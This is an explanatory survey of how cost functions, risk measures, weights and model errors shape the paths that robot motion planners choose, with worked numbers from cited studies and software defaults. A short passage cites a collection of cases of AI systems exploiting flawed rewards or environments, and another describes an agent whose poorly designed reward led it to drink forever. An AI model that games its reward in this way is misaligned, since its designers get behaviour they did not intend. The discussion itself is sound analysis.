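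Nishimura and colleagues tested the method in a simulation in which a pedestrian crosses the road, either slowly or quickly, in front of a car with a target speed of 14 m/s. With fewer than 16 forecasts, an ordinary forecaster combined with a CVaR planner underestimated the danger and kept the car too close to its target speed. They then made the pedestrians 25% slower than in the training data. The table gives the average danger cost over 500 episodes, where lower is safer.

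| Forecaster | Planner minimises | Forecasts | Danger cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Expected cost | 64 | 0.44 |
| Ordinary | CVaR | 64 | 0.37 |
| Risk-aware | Expected cost | 64 | 0.34 |
| Ordinary | CVaR | 1 | 0.46 |
| Risk-aware | Expected cost | 1 | 0.34 |

With pedestrians at their original speed, the first combination scored 0.23. The advantage over the CVaR planner is small with 64 forecasts, given the 0.02 margin of error on each figure, but clear with one forecast, because the CVaR of a single number is just that number.

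The method can still miss very rare events. A set of 256 training forecasts misses a one-in-a-thousand event 77% of the time, and Nishimura and colleagues warn that their forecaster may be inadequate for extremely unlikely catastrophes. At the most cautious setting, the forecaster underestimated the risk on the real traffic data. On that data, it also had to predict where the robot's own car was going, and when that prediction was wrong, it forecast dangers along a route the car didn't take.

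### Chance and ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain because the world varies, as with gusts of wind (aleatoric uncertainty), or because the model has seen too little data, as with an unfamiliar floor (epistemic uncertainty). More data would reduce epistemic uncertainty.

Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, separate the two by training several neural networks to predict the robot's next state. Each network predicts an average and a spread. The average spread across the networks measures chance, and the disagreement between them measures ignorance. The planner, called RAZER (risk-averse zero-order trajectory optimisation), needs no gradients and adds three terms to the designed cost:

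- a penalty proportional to the predicted chance variation
- a bonus proportional to the ignorance
- a large fixed penalty at each time step where the probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a set limit

The bonus sends the robot to unfamiliar places while it collects training data. In a simulated maze with three bridges over lava, the robot settled on one route and stopped exploring when trained without the bonus. With the bonus, the networks learned about all three bridges, including the shortest, where strong winds sometimes blow the robot off.

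Vlastelica and colleagues gave the same trained networks to two planners. One minimised only the expected cost. It sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of runs. The other also penalised chance and reached the goal in up to 96% of runs. Increasing the penalty's weight further made the robot so cautious that it moved slowly. In another simulation, a robot arm had to carry a box through an area where its grip was unreliable. With the penalty, it mostly slid the box along the table in that area and lifted it later.

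The penalty applies to any variation in the predicted state, even harmless variation. A wind that sometimes pushes the robot towards its goal raises the score as much as one that pushes it towards the lava, unless the expected cost is lower with the first wind.

*One Risk to Rule Them All* (2022) takes the opposite approach to ignorance, applying a single risk measure to both kinds of uncertainty so that actions with unfamiliar results score badly too. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because this method learns from a fixed set of recorded data, and a robot that can't collect more data gains nothing from exploring. RAZER's bonus makes sense while a robot is learning in a simulator, but it would be strange to keep it in the cost when the robot is carrying a cup past someone's face.

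### Failure probabilities in place of penalties

The weight on a danger penalty doesn't correspond to anything an engineer can measure. *Risk-constrained Motion Planning for Robot Locomotion* (Hackett, Gao and colleagues, 2020) instead has the designer set the highest acceptable probability that the whole motion fails. For each danger, a function gives the probability of failure during a short time window, based on quantities such as the force in the leg.

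The robot must survive every danger in every window, so the planner multiplies the survival probabilities. If two dangers each have a 50% chance of causing failure in each of three windows, the robot survives with probability 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

Σ log(survival probability) ≥ log(1 − accepted risk)

Hackett and colleagues give the optimiser an extra variable for each logarithm, which makes this constraint linear and keeps it manageable with many dangers.

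In the first test, a simulated puck had to cross 10 m in 10 seconds with as little force as possible, and there was a danger zone in the middle of the field. With an accepted risk of 0%, the puck went around the zone at a cost of 1,860. At 25%, 50% and 75%, it cut further into the zone, and the cost fell to 1,640, 1,380 and 1,000. At 100%, it went straight through at a cost of 606. A designer can compare these costs to see how much effort each increase in accepted risk saves.

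They then planned gaits for a one-legged hopping robot, treating any force above seven times its body weight as a risk to the electronics. For accepted risks of 0%, 20% and 50% per step, the model predicted speeds of 3.3, 3.5 and 3.7 m/s. The real robot reached at most 3.2 m/s, but it also ran faster when the planner accepted more risk.

Hackett and colleagues point out that engineers can measure failure probabilities and fit the functions to a robot's experience, but in these tests they chose the functions by hand. A true 50% risk per step would leave the robot about one chance in a thousand of surviving ten steps, yet it ran several laps with each gait. The percentages therefore worked as a setting for boldness rather than as measured probabilities. They also depend on the length of the time window. If a designer doubles the number of windows without adjusting the function, a path with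 a 25% risk appears to have a 44% risk.

The formula also assumes that the windows are independent, so a 1% risk in each of 100 windows gives a total risk of 63%. But if the risk comes from a cracked leg that either fails at once or never fails, the total may still be close to 1%. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) allows for such dependence between windows, as when a drone carries a load of unknown mass, and limits the CVaR of safety violations over the whole motion.

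Other planners limit the collision probability over shorter stretches of the path. *Stochastic Neural Signed Swept Volume for Real-time Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), which plans for robot arms, sets a limit for each path segment, and *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) sets one for each time step. A limit of 1% on each of 20 independent segments still allows an 18% chance of a collision somewhere along the path.

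A designer can also write risk into the cost without any probabilities. Salzman, Hou and Srinivasa (2017), in *Efficient motion planning for problems lacking optimal substructure*, mark certain areas as risk zones. Travel elsewhere costs 1 per unit of time, but an unbroken stay of length T in a risk zone costs eᵀ − 1. One stay of 2 units therefore costs 6.39, while two separate stays of 1 unit cost a total of 3.44. This suits a robot that has to get past an observer who needs time to notice it. Hackett and colleagues' formula would give the same risk to one stay of 2 units and two stays of 1 unit at the same distance from the danger, which suits a hazard that can strike at any moment.

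The exponential cost makes the search harder. In an example by Salzman and colleagues, a robot can reach a point inside the risk zone by a short route with a long exposure, at a cost of 0.5 + (e^1.5 − 1) = 3.98, or by a longer route with less exposure, at a cost of 3 + (e − 1) = 4.72. If the robot must continue through the zone for another 0.5 units, the totals become 6.89 and 6.48, so the longer route has the lower cost. Standard shortest-path algorithms would miss this route because they discard the higher-cost way of reaching a point. Salzman and colleagues had to write a new algorithm that tracks where each path entered the zone.

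### Risk-aware planners in 2026

Beklaryan and colleagues' planner builds on MPPI, which replans by averaging random variations of the motor commands. It adds a penalty when the CVaR of getting too close to an obstacle is above a threshold. Because the forecasts of obstacle positions may be wrong, the planner considers every distribution of positions within a distance ε of the forecast distribution. This distance is roughly how far the forecast positions would have to move, on average, to produce the other distribution.

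Searching through all these distributions would take too long. Beklaryan and colleagues prove that the worst CVaR among them exceeds the CVaR of the forecasts by at most ε divided by the tail share. For the worst 5%, this bound is 20ε, and adding it to the CVaR of the forecasts is equivalent to widening the safety margin by 20ε.

They compared it with three other planners in simulations of a small vehicle at a roundabout and of a drone flying among two others. Each planner ran 100 times per scenario, and the planners that used forecasts received ten forecasts for each obstacle and time step.

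| Planner | Vehicle runs with a collision | Drone runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| MPPI without a risk term | 100 | 100 |
| MPPI with estimated collision probability | 24 | 95 |
| Earlier CVaR planner, no margin | 52 | 47 |
| New planner, no correction | 67 | 37 |
| Earlier CVaR planner, widened margin | 0 | 2 |
| New planner, with correction | 0 | 1 |

With ten forecasts, the CVaR over the worst 5% is the worst forecast, and the vehicle collided in more than half of the runs when CVaR was used on its own. The wider margin prevented the collisions in both CVaR planners. For the vehicle, this margin was 1.88 m, more than twice its 0.8 m length. At that margin, the new planner completed the task at a lower average cost than the other (7.29 against 9.95), so its way of applying the penalty made the driving less conservative.

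Beklaryan and colleagues chose ε by trying different values and do not claim a safety guarantee. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. In their tests on real drones, the new planner also had no collisions, but there were only five runs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

Kelkar, Dokania and Nakka (2026), in *Risk-Aware Kinodynamic Motion Planning Under Uncertainty For Safe Navigation on Planetary Environments*, start from a sampling planner's path and use CVaR in a sequence of convex approximations like TrajOpt's. They report that this reduced risk by more than 97% in simulation and hardware experiments. The figure refers to risk measured by CVaR, so it does not necessarily mean 97% fewer failures.

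*DiffCVaR* (2026) notes that planners with a fixed risk level can become too cautious in dense, fast-changing surroundings. Adjusting the level as the robot moves can help, but the rules for doing so are hard to tune.

### The cost under the risk measure

All these measures need a cost as input, and the collision cost of 100 in the two-path example was arbitrary. If the designer sets it to 10, the CVaR of path A falls to 2.8 and path A beats path B. If the designer instead minimises expected cost and sets the collision cost above 201, path B beats path A without any special risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone call this second approach "cost function hacking" and warn that it can lead to irrational behaviour, but their axioms don't specify how much a collision should cost.

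The designer also decides how to measure danger. *RCSP* subtracts a weighted CVaR of danger from the robot's average progress, and lists inverse clearance, the largest safety violation and a near-miss cost as possible measures. The largest safety violation is the same for all passes outside the safety margin, but under inverse clearance, passing a person at 6 cm is ten times as dangerous as passing at 60 cm.

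The danger cost in Nishimura and colleagues' experiments depends on how soon the car and the pedestrian would be closest if neither changed speed or direction, and on how far apart they would then be. Two hand-set parameters determine how quickly the cost falls as that time and distance increase. With the time parameter from one of their illustrations, a direct collision has a cost of 0.54 if it is half a second away and 0.00005 if it is two seconds away. At the moment of contact the cost is 1 whether the car is moving at 1 m/s or 14 m/s, so this term does not penalise a faster impact more than a slower one, even at the most cautious risk level.

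## How weights and functional forms favour some paths

A danger cost that omits impact speed can favour some paths over others. The weights, the units and the shape of each term also do this, often in ways the designer never considered.

### Weights and units

The weights in a cost function set how much of one quantity can be traded for another. Suppose a cost adds 1 for each second of travel and 0.1 for each degree of the cup's largest tilt. A path that saves a second then has a lower total cost as long as it adds less than 10 degrees of tilt. If a programmer switches the tilt to radians and leaves the weight at 0.1, that limit rises to 10 radians, or 573 degrees, so tilt hardly affects which path the optimiser chooses. If the cost uses the square of the tilt, the same switch shrinks the tilt term by a factor of about 3,300.

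Changing the number of waypoints can have the same effect as changing units. If a joint turns 90 degrees in 10 equal steps, the squared steps add up to 810. In 100 steps, they add up to 81, while an obstacle cost that adds a fixed amount for each colliding waypoint rises about tenfold. With the same weights, the finer steps therefore shift the balance between the two terms by a factor of about 100.

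*Position* (2025), which is about training neural networks, points out that a penalty coefficient sets a trade-off between terms and does not directly set the level each term reaches. In its example, the search for a coefficient that would give a network density of 50% started from coefficients that gave 25% and 85%, and needed five more full training runs. Planning a robot's path takes far less time, but a designer who wants 5 cm of clearance also has to try weights and measure the results. A weight that gives 5 cm at one shelf may give 3 cm at another.

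### Scaling every term to the same range

Pavlichenko and Behnke (2017), in *Efficient Stochastic Multicriteria Arm Trajectory Optimization*, tried to make weights easier to understand. They extended STOMP with a cost that has five terms, for obstacles, joint limits, hand constraints, duration and torque. For a valid movement between two waypoints, each term lies between 0 and 1, and users weight the obstacle, duration and torque terms from 0 to 1. An invalid movement, such as a collision, has a cost far above 1, so the optimiser can't offset it with small cost reductions elsewhere.

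They planned the same shelf task with three obstacle weights. With a weight of 0, the arm followed the fastest path and passed close to the shelf. With a weight of 1, it stayed very far from the shelf and took the longest. A weight of 0.5 produced a path between these two. In a separate test with a 5 kg load, the torque term made the robot keep its elbow bent while turning its torso and extend its arm only afterwards.

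With all weights at 0.5, the extra terms lengthened planning by about 30% compared with using obstacles, joint limits and hand constraints alone, and by 71% when the gripper also had to keep its orientation. The success rate stayed the same.

Even when every term is scaled from 0 to 1, the effect of its weight depends on what the designer counts as 0 and 1. The obstacle term falls linearly from 1 at the smallest acceptable distance to 0 at the distance where obstacles stop mattering. If these distances are 2 cm and 22 cm, each centimetre of clearance lowers the term by 0.05. If the designer moves the outer limit to 42 cm, each centimetre lowers it by only 0.025, so the user's weight of 0.5 has half the effect. Similarly, the duration term is divided by the time the initial trajectory would take at low speed, so choosing a slower reference speed makes each second add less to the term.

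### The shape of a penalty

Suppose the safety margin is 10 cm. Path A has one waypoint that goes 8 cm into the margin, and path B has three waypoints that each go 4 cm into it. The preferred path depends on how the cost function turns these distances into a penalty.

| Penalty | Path A | Path B | Preferred path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for each waypoint inside the margin | 1 | 3 | A |
| Depth | 8 | 12 | A |
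| Squared depth | 64 | 48 | B |
| Greatest depth only | 8 | 4 | B |

Which of these formulas is suitable depends on what the margin is for. If it allows for error in the camera's measurements, three passes at 6 cm may well be safer than one at 2 cm, but a single short visit may be better if the margin marks an area where the robot disturbs someone's work.

The way a planner combines measurements along the path also affects which path it favours. Pavlichenko and Behnke check several postures between neighbouring waypoints and count only the cost of the worst one. One long movement past a shelf edge can therefore have a lower total cost than five short ones at the same distance from the edge. CHOMP avoids this by scaling the cost with distance travelled.

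### Smoothness, duration and horizon

The weights that designers can put on velocity, acceleration and jerk favour different movements. MathWorks' *chompSmoothnessOptions*, part of the documentation for a CHOMP planner in MATLAB, lists all three. Suppose a joint has to turn 90 degrees in five seconds with no obstacles in the way:

- Minimising squared velocity gives a constant 18 degrees per second, with an abrupt start and stop.
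- Minimising squared acceleration, with the joint at rest at both ends, gives a peak of 27 degrees per second halfway.
- Minimising squared jerk, with no acceleration at the ends either, gives a peak of about 34 degrees per second.

The jerk measure gives the gentlest start and the fastest middle. That suits a robot lifting a full cup off a shelf, but is less suitable if a vase stands halfway along the path.

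The duration also changes the balance between the terms. Doubling the time taken to follow the same path, for example from five seconds to ten, halves the total squared velocity and divides the total squared acceleration by 8 and the total squared jerk by 32. An obstacle cost summed over the distance travelled, as in CHOMP, stays the same, so the other terms have less influence relative to it.

The original STOMP fixes the trajectory's duration in advance. The ROS guide's example settings use 60 waypoints 0.1 seconds apart, so a short reach and a long one both get about six seconds. A later step computes new timing for the finished path. The optimiser therefore measures smoothness at speeds the robot may never use.

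Letting the optimiser choose the duration brings other problems. Pavlichenko and Behnke describe T-CHOMP, an extension of CHOMP that also optimises timing. According to its developers, without fine tuning it could return a supposedly collision-free path on which the robot moved slowly through an obstacle. Pavlichenko and Behnke therefore add a large cost for exceeding a speed limit that falls as the robot nears an obstacle. This cost favours slow motion near obstacles, which CHOMP's objective does not. In their test, the arm sped up to its maximum of 1 radian per second and slowed down well before it reached the shelf wall.

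An online planner may score only the next few seconds, which favours paths that postpone their costs. Suppose one route costs 2 in each of the first three seconds and 10 in the fourth, when the arm has to squeeze past a lamp. Another route costs 3 every second. A planner with a three-second horizon chooses the first route, which totals 6 against 9, but one with a four-second horizon chooses the second, which totals 12 against 16. Designers can add a term that estimates the costs beyond the horizon, but they have to write that term by hand too.

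### A compromise that no weights can select

Some paths remain out of reach however carefully a designer sets the weights. Suppose an arm can take three paths, with these scores for time and risk:

| Path | Time | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 10 |
| Safe | 10 | 1 |
| Compromise | 6 | 6 |

Only the ratio of the weights affects which path is cheapest, so let the weight on time be w and the weight on risk 1 − w. The weighted sums are then:

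- fast: w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 9w
- safe: 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w
- compromise: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

The first two sums always add up to 11, so the lower of them is at most 5.5. The compromise's sum is always 6, so it is never selected, whatever the weights, even though neither of the other paths is better on both time and risk.

As w increases, the planner chooses the safe path until w reaches 0.5, then switches to the fast one without ever choosing the compromise. If the compromise scored 5 on both counts, the planner would choose it, but only for w between about 0.44 and 0.56.

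A path is Pareto-optimal if no other path is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. All three paths here are Pareto-optimal. A weighted sum can find only those on the convex hull of the set, roughly the ones a straight line can touch from below on a plot of time against risk. *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023) describes the same limitation for optimal control in general.

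These gaps arise in ordinary surroundings. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* (2023) explains that they appear when there is more than one way around the obstacles. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* (2026) gives the example of an indoor mobile robot for which no weights produce the path between the obstacles, even though that path matches the user's preferences.

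Changing the functional form of the terms can give the compromise path the lowest cost. If the designer squares time and risk before adding them with equal weights, the fast and safe paths each have a cost of 101, and the compromise has a cost of 72.

### Constraints, priorities and worst-term costs

A constraint on risk can also select the compromise. If the planner minimises time and risk is capped at 7, only the safe path and the compromise qualify, and the planner picks the compromise because it is faster. *Position* notes that this method can reach every Pareto-optimal trade-off. Designers can also set the limit in a unit they can measure.

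They still have to know the right limit. With a limit of 5, the planner returns the safe path, but with a limit of 0.5 it finds no path. As with the exact penalties in TrajOpt, anything below the limit adds nothing to the cost.

Under strict priorities, the planner minimises risk first and uses time only to choose among paths with equal risk. In the example it picks the safe path, and would do so even if that path took 1,000 units of time. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows that no single combined score can reproduce strict priorities when paths vary continuously. Even with a weight of 1,000 on risk and 1 on time, saving one unit of time outweighs an increase in risk of 0.0005. The planner therefore has to optimise in stages or compare the scores in order of priority. Designers can soften the rule by accepting any risk within 5 of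 the minimum. The planner then picks the compromise path, but this limit is a constraint on risk.

A third remedy is to minimise the largest weighted term instead of the sum. With both weights at 0.5, the fast and safe paths each score 5 and the compromise scores 3. The compromise has the lowest score for any w between 0.375 and 0.625. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization* proves that this method can return every path that a weighted sum can, and sometimes more.

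If only the worst term counts, a path with scores of 6 and 2 ties with one that scores 6 and 6. Adding a small multiple of the ordinary sum breaks the tie. Using the worst term also makes the search harder. As with Salzman and colleagues' exponential cost, a planner can't simply discard the higher-cost of two ways to reach the same point, in this case because the rest of the path may determine which term is largest. *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization Using Large Neighbourhood Search* proposes a faster search because this difficulty has limited the method's use in robotics.

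All these methods return one path for each setting. The planner in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* instead keeps every path that no other path beats and refines the whole set in a single search. The user still has to choose, but can choose among actual paths.

### When a higher collision penalty stops the work

Raising the weight on collisions can keep a robot from completing its task. Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) studied a simulated arm that learns to press a button on a box in *Trajectory First*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) that maximises a reward. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed.

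At each step, the arm's reward is 2.5 times the depth to which it has pressed the button, plus a tiny bonus for being close. A penalty of 0.2 × tanh(F/20) is subtracted, where F is the largest force against any other part of the box. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty for a force of 600 is almost the same as for a force of 60. If the simulator works in metres and newtons, pressing the button 2 cm deep adds 0.05 per step, and scraping the box with a force of 5 newtons subtracts about the same amount.

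Braun and colleagues then raised the collision penalty substantially and trained policies with Domino, an existing method for finding several different ways to do a task. These policies never touched the button or the box, and their final rewards were close to zero.

Even under the raised penalty, a clean press would have been better than avoiding the box, since it involves no collision with the rest of the box. Braun and colleagues' own method first searches over whole smooth movements and then uses the good ones to start the learning. With the same raised penalty, all of its policies pressed the button, although their rewards also fell. The failure therefore came from the penalty and the search together. Domino's early, clumsy attempts probably made the area around the button seem too heavily penalised to explore.

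The experiment used five random seeds in simulation. A trajectory optimiser with a fixed goal can't stay away from that goal. The closest parallel is STOMP, where one very large penalty can hide the differences between the remaining costs.

### Tuning by trial and error

Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), and 92% said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. Booth and colleagues tested the possible effects of this practice in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as many steps as possible without hunger, but it can eat only when it is not thirsty. A reward function assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

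Researchers trained agents with 5,196 reward functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did the real task. They then changed the discount factor, which sets how quickly future rewards lose value and so acts as a soft planning horizon. With a factor of 0.99, a reward 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value, and with 0.8 it keeps about 1%. The rankings for these two factors had a correlation of only 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

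Switching the learning algorithm had a similar effect. Over 1,000,000 training steps, one reward function averaged 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. The gap was smaller in 30 further runs but still large.

Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with experience in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Of the submitted reward functions, 53% did not encode the task for all placements of food and water. Most participants had ranked how good each state was without considering how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, and the best policy under that reward was to stand at the water and drink forever.

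A designer can easily make the mistake of giving each tilted waypoint a cost of 1 and each near-collision a cost of 5 because a near-collision is worse. The optimiser will still choose one near-collision over six tilted waypoints.

Of the 22 participants who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted to their algorithm or its settings. Booth and colleagues counted a participant as overfitting if an earlier attempt did much better than the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test is lenient, since a poor result with any one of the three is enough. The study also covers a single toy task, and most participants were students.

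Still, overfitting of this kind is plausible for trajectory costs. If a CHOMP trajectory gets stuck in a shelf, an engineer may raise the obstacle weight until the trajectory comes free. If a colleague later switches to a better optimiser, the high weight stays in the settings and produces unnecessarily wide detours.

### The weights that users inherit

Many users start from default values. In MoveIt, the file that loads CHOMP's settings, *chomp_interface.cpp* (Jones, 2012), sets the smoothness weight to 0.1 and the obstacle weight to 1.0 unless the user enters other values. Within the smoothness term, acceleration has a weight of 1, while velocity and jerk have weights of 0. The clearance setting is 0.2, or 20 cm if distances are in metres. In a shelf compartment 35 cm wide, like those in Pavlichenko and Behnke's tests, every point is within 20 cm of a wall, so the obstacle cost is positive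 everywhere inside.

The weights of 0.1 and 1.0 go back at least to an early ROS version of CHOMP, where Kalakrishnan used them in *chomp_parameters.cpp*. The example in MathWorks' *manipulatorCHOMP* instead uses 0.001 for smoothness and 10 for collisions, a ratio of 1 to 10,000 rather than 1 to 10. The two programs may scale their terms differently, so copying weights from one to the other could change the robot's behaviour considerably.

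Defaults can also differ within one family of software. Kavraki Lab's *Robowflex v0.1*, a library built around MoveIt, sets CHOMP's default obstacle weight to 0.0, which switches off the obstacle cost. In January 2022, MoveIt's developers updated the CHOMP configuration values to match the defaults in the code, according to the changelog on ROS Index.

MoveIt also offers a recovery option for CHOMP, which is off by default. When the option is on and planning fails, the program changes some parameters and tries again, up to five times. The path may then come from settings the user never entered.

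In MoveIt's *cost_functions.hpp* (2023), STOMP's default cost function gives a fixed penalty to a posture in collision and none to any other. The program then spreads the penalty over neighbouring waypoints, so a single colliding waypoint keeps about 40% of it and the waypoints on either side get about 24% each. MoveIt's planning code (2023) fixes the penalties for collisions and for violated constraints at 1.0 each, with a note to make them adjustable. A user who switches from CHOMP to STOMP therefore loses CHOMP's explicit 20 cm margin, although STOMP's random variations still favour some clearance.

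Kayser (2023) announced this version in *Optimization-based planning with STOMP* and wrote that a replacement for the missing distance cost was in progress. Kayser had also lowered the default sensitivity, h in STOMP's weighting formula, from 10 to 0.5 without extensive benchmarking. Kayser had never seen this parameter in the previous MoveIt version's configuration files and suspected that few users had heard of it.

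### When a built-in preference is useful

A planner without such preferences is not neutral either. RRTConnect, MoveIt's default planner, accepts any collision-free path, and Kayser warns that the result may pass close to obstacles. Designers who want short, smooth or cautious movements have to build in a preference for them, and a strong preference may be right for the task. Pavlichenko and Behnke, for example, changed the obstacle weight on their robot Momaro to get either safe or fast movements around the same obstacle.

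This defence works when users know what the preference is and can change it. A statement such as "at this shelf, a weight of 0.5 gives 6 cm of clearance and takes four seconds" would let them judge whether the setting suits their task, although they would have to measure again for a different shelf. Most settings files contain only the weight. The ROS guide, for example, lists STOMP's smoothness weight of 0.1, but users have to read the source code to learn that STOMP assigns the same cost to a clearance of 1 mm as to one of 20 cm.

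## What a designed cost leaves out of the real system

A cost function scores a predicted movement. The program computes the score before the real arm moves, using a simplified model of the robot and a map of the room. If the map shows a vase 3 cm too far to the left, the arm may hit it even though the cost function ranks paths exactly as the designer wants.

### Cost error and model error

The misplaced vase is a model error, because the cost function received a wrong prediction. In a cost error, the program predicts the outcomes correctly but the cost function ranks them wrongly, as when a cup arrives upside down because the cost has no term for tilt. If exact predictions would have led the planner to a choice the designers were happy with, the fault was in the model.

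Errors in the model and in the cost function can both affect the same path. Suppose the planner predicts a cost of 9. After the arm moves, the same formula gives 12 using the measured clearances and times, but designers who saw the cup spill would have given the movement a cost of 20. The model error is then 3 and the cost function error is 8, for a total of 11. This example treats the intended cost as a number, though designers can usually say only which of two outcomes they prefer.

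*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems behaved unexpectedly, makes a similar distinction between flawed rewards and flawed training environments. A flawed reward needs rewriting, while a flawed environment needs bug fixes or extra constraints. The paper calls the boundary fuzzy because the reward and the environment define the task together. The boundary is also fuzzy in motion planning, where a safety margin is part of the cost but designers often add it to make up for errors in the map.

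### Shapes, maps and movement

*Gaussian Process Distance Fields Obstacle and Ground Constraints for Safe Navigation* (Uttsha, Le Gentil and colleagues, 2024) adapts CHOMP for wheeled and legged robots and for guiding people, including people with impaired vision. The planner models the robot or person as an upright cylinder. A robot 70 cm long and 30 cm wide needs a cylinder 76 cm across, so the planner would reject a 70 cm gap that the robot could walk straight through.

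That simplification errs on the safe side, but others miss collisions, including some of TrajOpt's own approximations and the fast collision check used by the sampling planners in its benchmark.

The map can also be incomplete. A scanner records only surfaces, and Uttsha and colleagues measure the distance to the scanned points without a sign to distinguish inside from outside. The middle of a box 1 m wide is then 50 cm from the nearest point, so with a 20 cm margin it has the same low cost as open floor. Their planner starts from a path that a graph search finds through connected empty cells, which should keep the path out of the box. But the search can't account for a glass door that the scanner missed.

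A map also describes the room at only one moment, but someone walking at 1.2 m/s covers 6 m during a five-second plan. Forecasts of people's movements help only if they are accurate. In simulations by Nishimura and colleagues, the average danger cost nearly doubled when pedestrians walked more slowly than in the training data, even though the planner and cost function were the same. Some of that rise may be because slow pedestrians spend longer on the road.

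Finally, the motors may not follow the plan. If every joint runs a tenth of a second late, the hand stays on the planned path but arrives late, which matters only if something else is moving. But if an arm is stretched to 80 cm and the shoulder alone lags by 2 degrees, the hand is almost 3 cm off the path. The hopping robot of Hackett and colleagues also ran more slowly than its model predicted.

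### Friction and contact

Contact is harder to predict than free movement. The textbook chapter *Advanced Topics in Planning* points out that the behaviour of a robot and its surroundings changes abruptly when contact begins or ends. For example, a foot 1 mm above the floor carries none of the robot's weight but may carry all of it after touching down.

Drnach and Zhao (2020), in *Robust Trajectory Optimization over Uncertain Terrain with Stochastic Complementarity*, start from a planner that chooses movements and contact forces together. It obeys the rule that the gap between foot and ground and the force between them can't both be positive. If the height of the ground is uncertain, no single plan obeys this rule for every possible height. Drnach and Zhao therefore replace the rule with a penalty, the expected value of

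min(force, gap)²

over a normal distribution of heights. They treat uncertain friction in the same way. The penalty has a hand-set weight of 100,000 in most tests, which they needed to bring it to the same order of magnitude as the other costs.

In one simulation, a force had to slide a 1 kg block 5 m in one second and bring it to rest. The ordinary plan assumed a friction coefficient of 0.5. If the real value is 0.3, the block's acceleration is off by 0.2 × 9.8 = 1.96 m/s², which puts its position off by about 0.98 m after one second. With friction between 0.3 and 0.7 and no feedback, the simulated block ended up as much as 1 m from the target. Plans that allowed for uncertain friction pushed harder for a shorter time and reduced this spread to 0.22 m.

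More allowance for uncertainty did not always help. With a standard deviation of 1.0, twice the average friction, the planner produced a movement with no friction, which is impossible for a heavy block on a rough floor. The block missed the target by 2.4 m on average. Drnach and Zhao note that this failure depends on the units, and that expressing the contact force as an impulse could have avoided it. A plan made for the lowest friction in the range missed by 0.95 m on average, and its results varied about as much as those of the ordinary plan.

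Uncertainty about ground height made the planner lift a simulated one-legged hopper's foot higher, by 4.7% at the smallest uncertainty and 74.1% at the largest, while the body rose by at most 3.1%. Drnach and Zhao compared only planned movements in this experiment, so the results don't show whether higher steps reduce falls. They also concede that their penalty has no physical meaning, which makes its weight hard to choose from measurements.

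### What the obstacle is

A distance field contains no information about what an object is. Uttsha and colleagues separate the ground from everything else, but their obstacle cost still depends only on distance. CHOMP's formula assigns the same cost to a point on the robot whether it is 10 cm from a face or 10 cm from a cardboard box. A more accurate map would not change this, so the error is in the cost function.

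A designer could set a margin of 50 cm around people and 5 cm around boxes. This corrects the cost error but makes a model error possible, because the program must now recognise people, and anyone it fails to recognise gets the 5 cm margin.

The omission does little harm where there are no people. Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007) describe factories that usually ban people from the area while a robot is moving, and where engineers can control the lighting and the position of objects. The same cost function would be inadequate if the robot worked in a kitchen.

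### Why optimisation magnifies errors

If a number of paths have the same real cost, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero, the score of a path picked at random is right on average. But an optimiser picks the path with the lowest score, which here is the one whose error lowers its score the most. The table shows how far that path's score falls below its real cost on average, in standard deviations of the error.

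| Number of paths | Independent errors | Errors with a correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

This is known as the optimiser's curse, and its equivalent in auctions is the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the average winning bid was $10.01. For correlated errors, it multiplies the effect by √(1 − λ), where λ is the correlation, so a correlation of 0.75 halves the effect. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) explains that an error shared by all candidates does not affect the choice. If a program overestimates the duration of every path by one second, the ranking stays the same.

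In practice, the paths' real costs differ too. If those costs are normally distributed, with the same standard deviation as the errors and independent of them, the lowest-scoring of 1,000 paths appears 4.6 of those standard deviations better than the average path. Half of that advantage is real. Under these assumptions, a wider search still finds better paths, but their scores overstate the improvement.

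*SAFER* (2026) proves that, even after a perfect search, the plan its driving planner chooses can be worse than the best available one by at most the size of the model's error on the chosen plan plus the size of its error on the best plan. More computing time can't reduce either error.

Errors from missing objects are not normally distributed, and they can make a wider search harmful. Suppose one candidate path in 100 leads through an unmapped glass door, and such a path always gets the lowest score because it is the shortest. A planner that tries ten random candidates finds one about 10% of the time. With 1,000 candidates, it almost always finds one, and the robot hits the glass.

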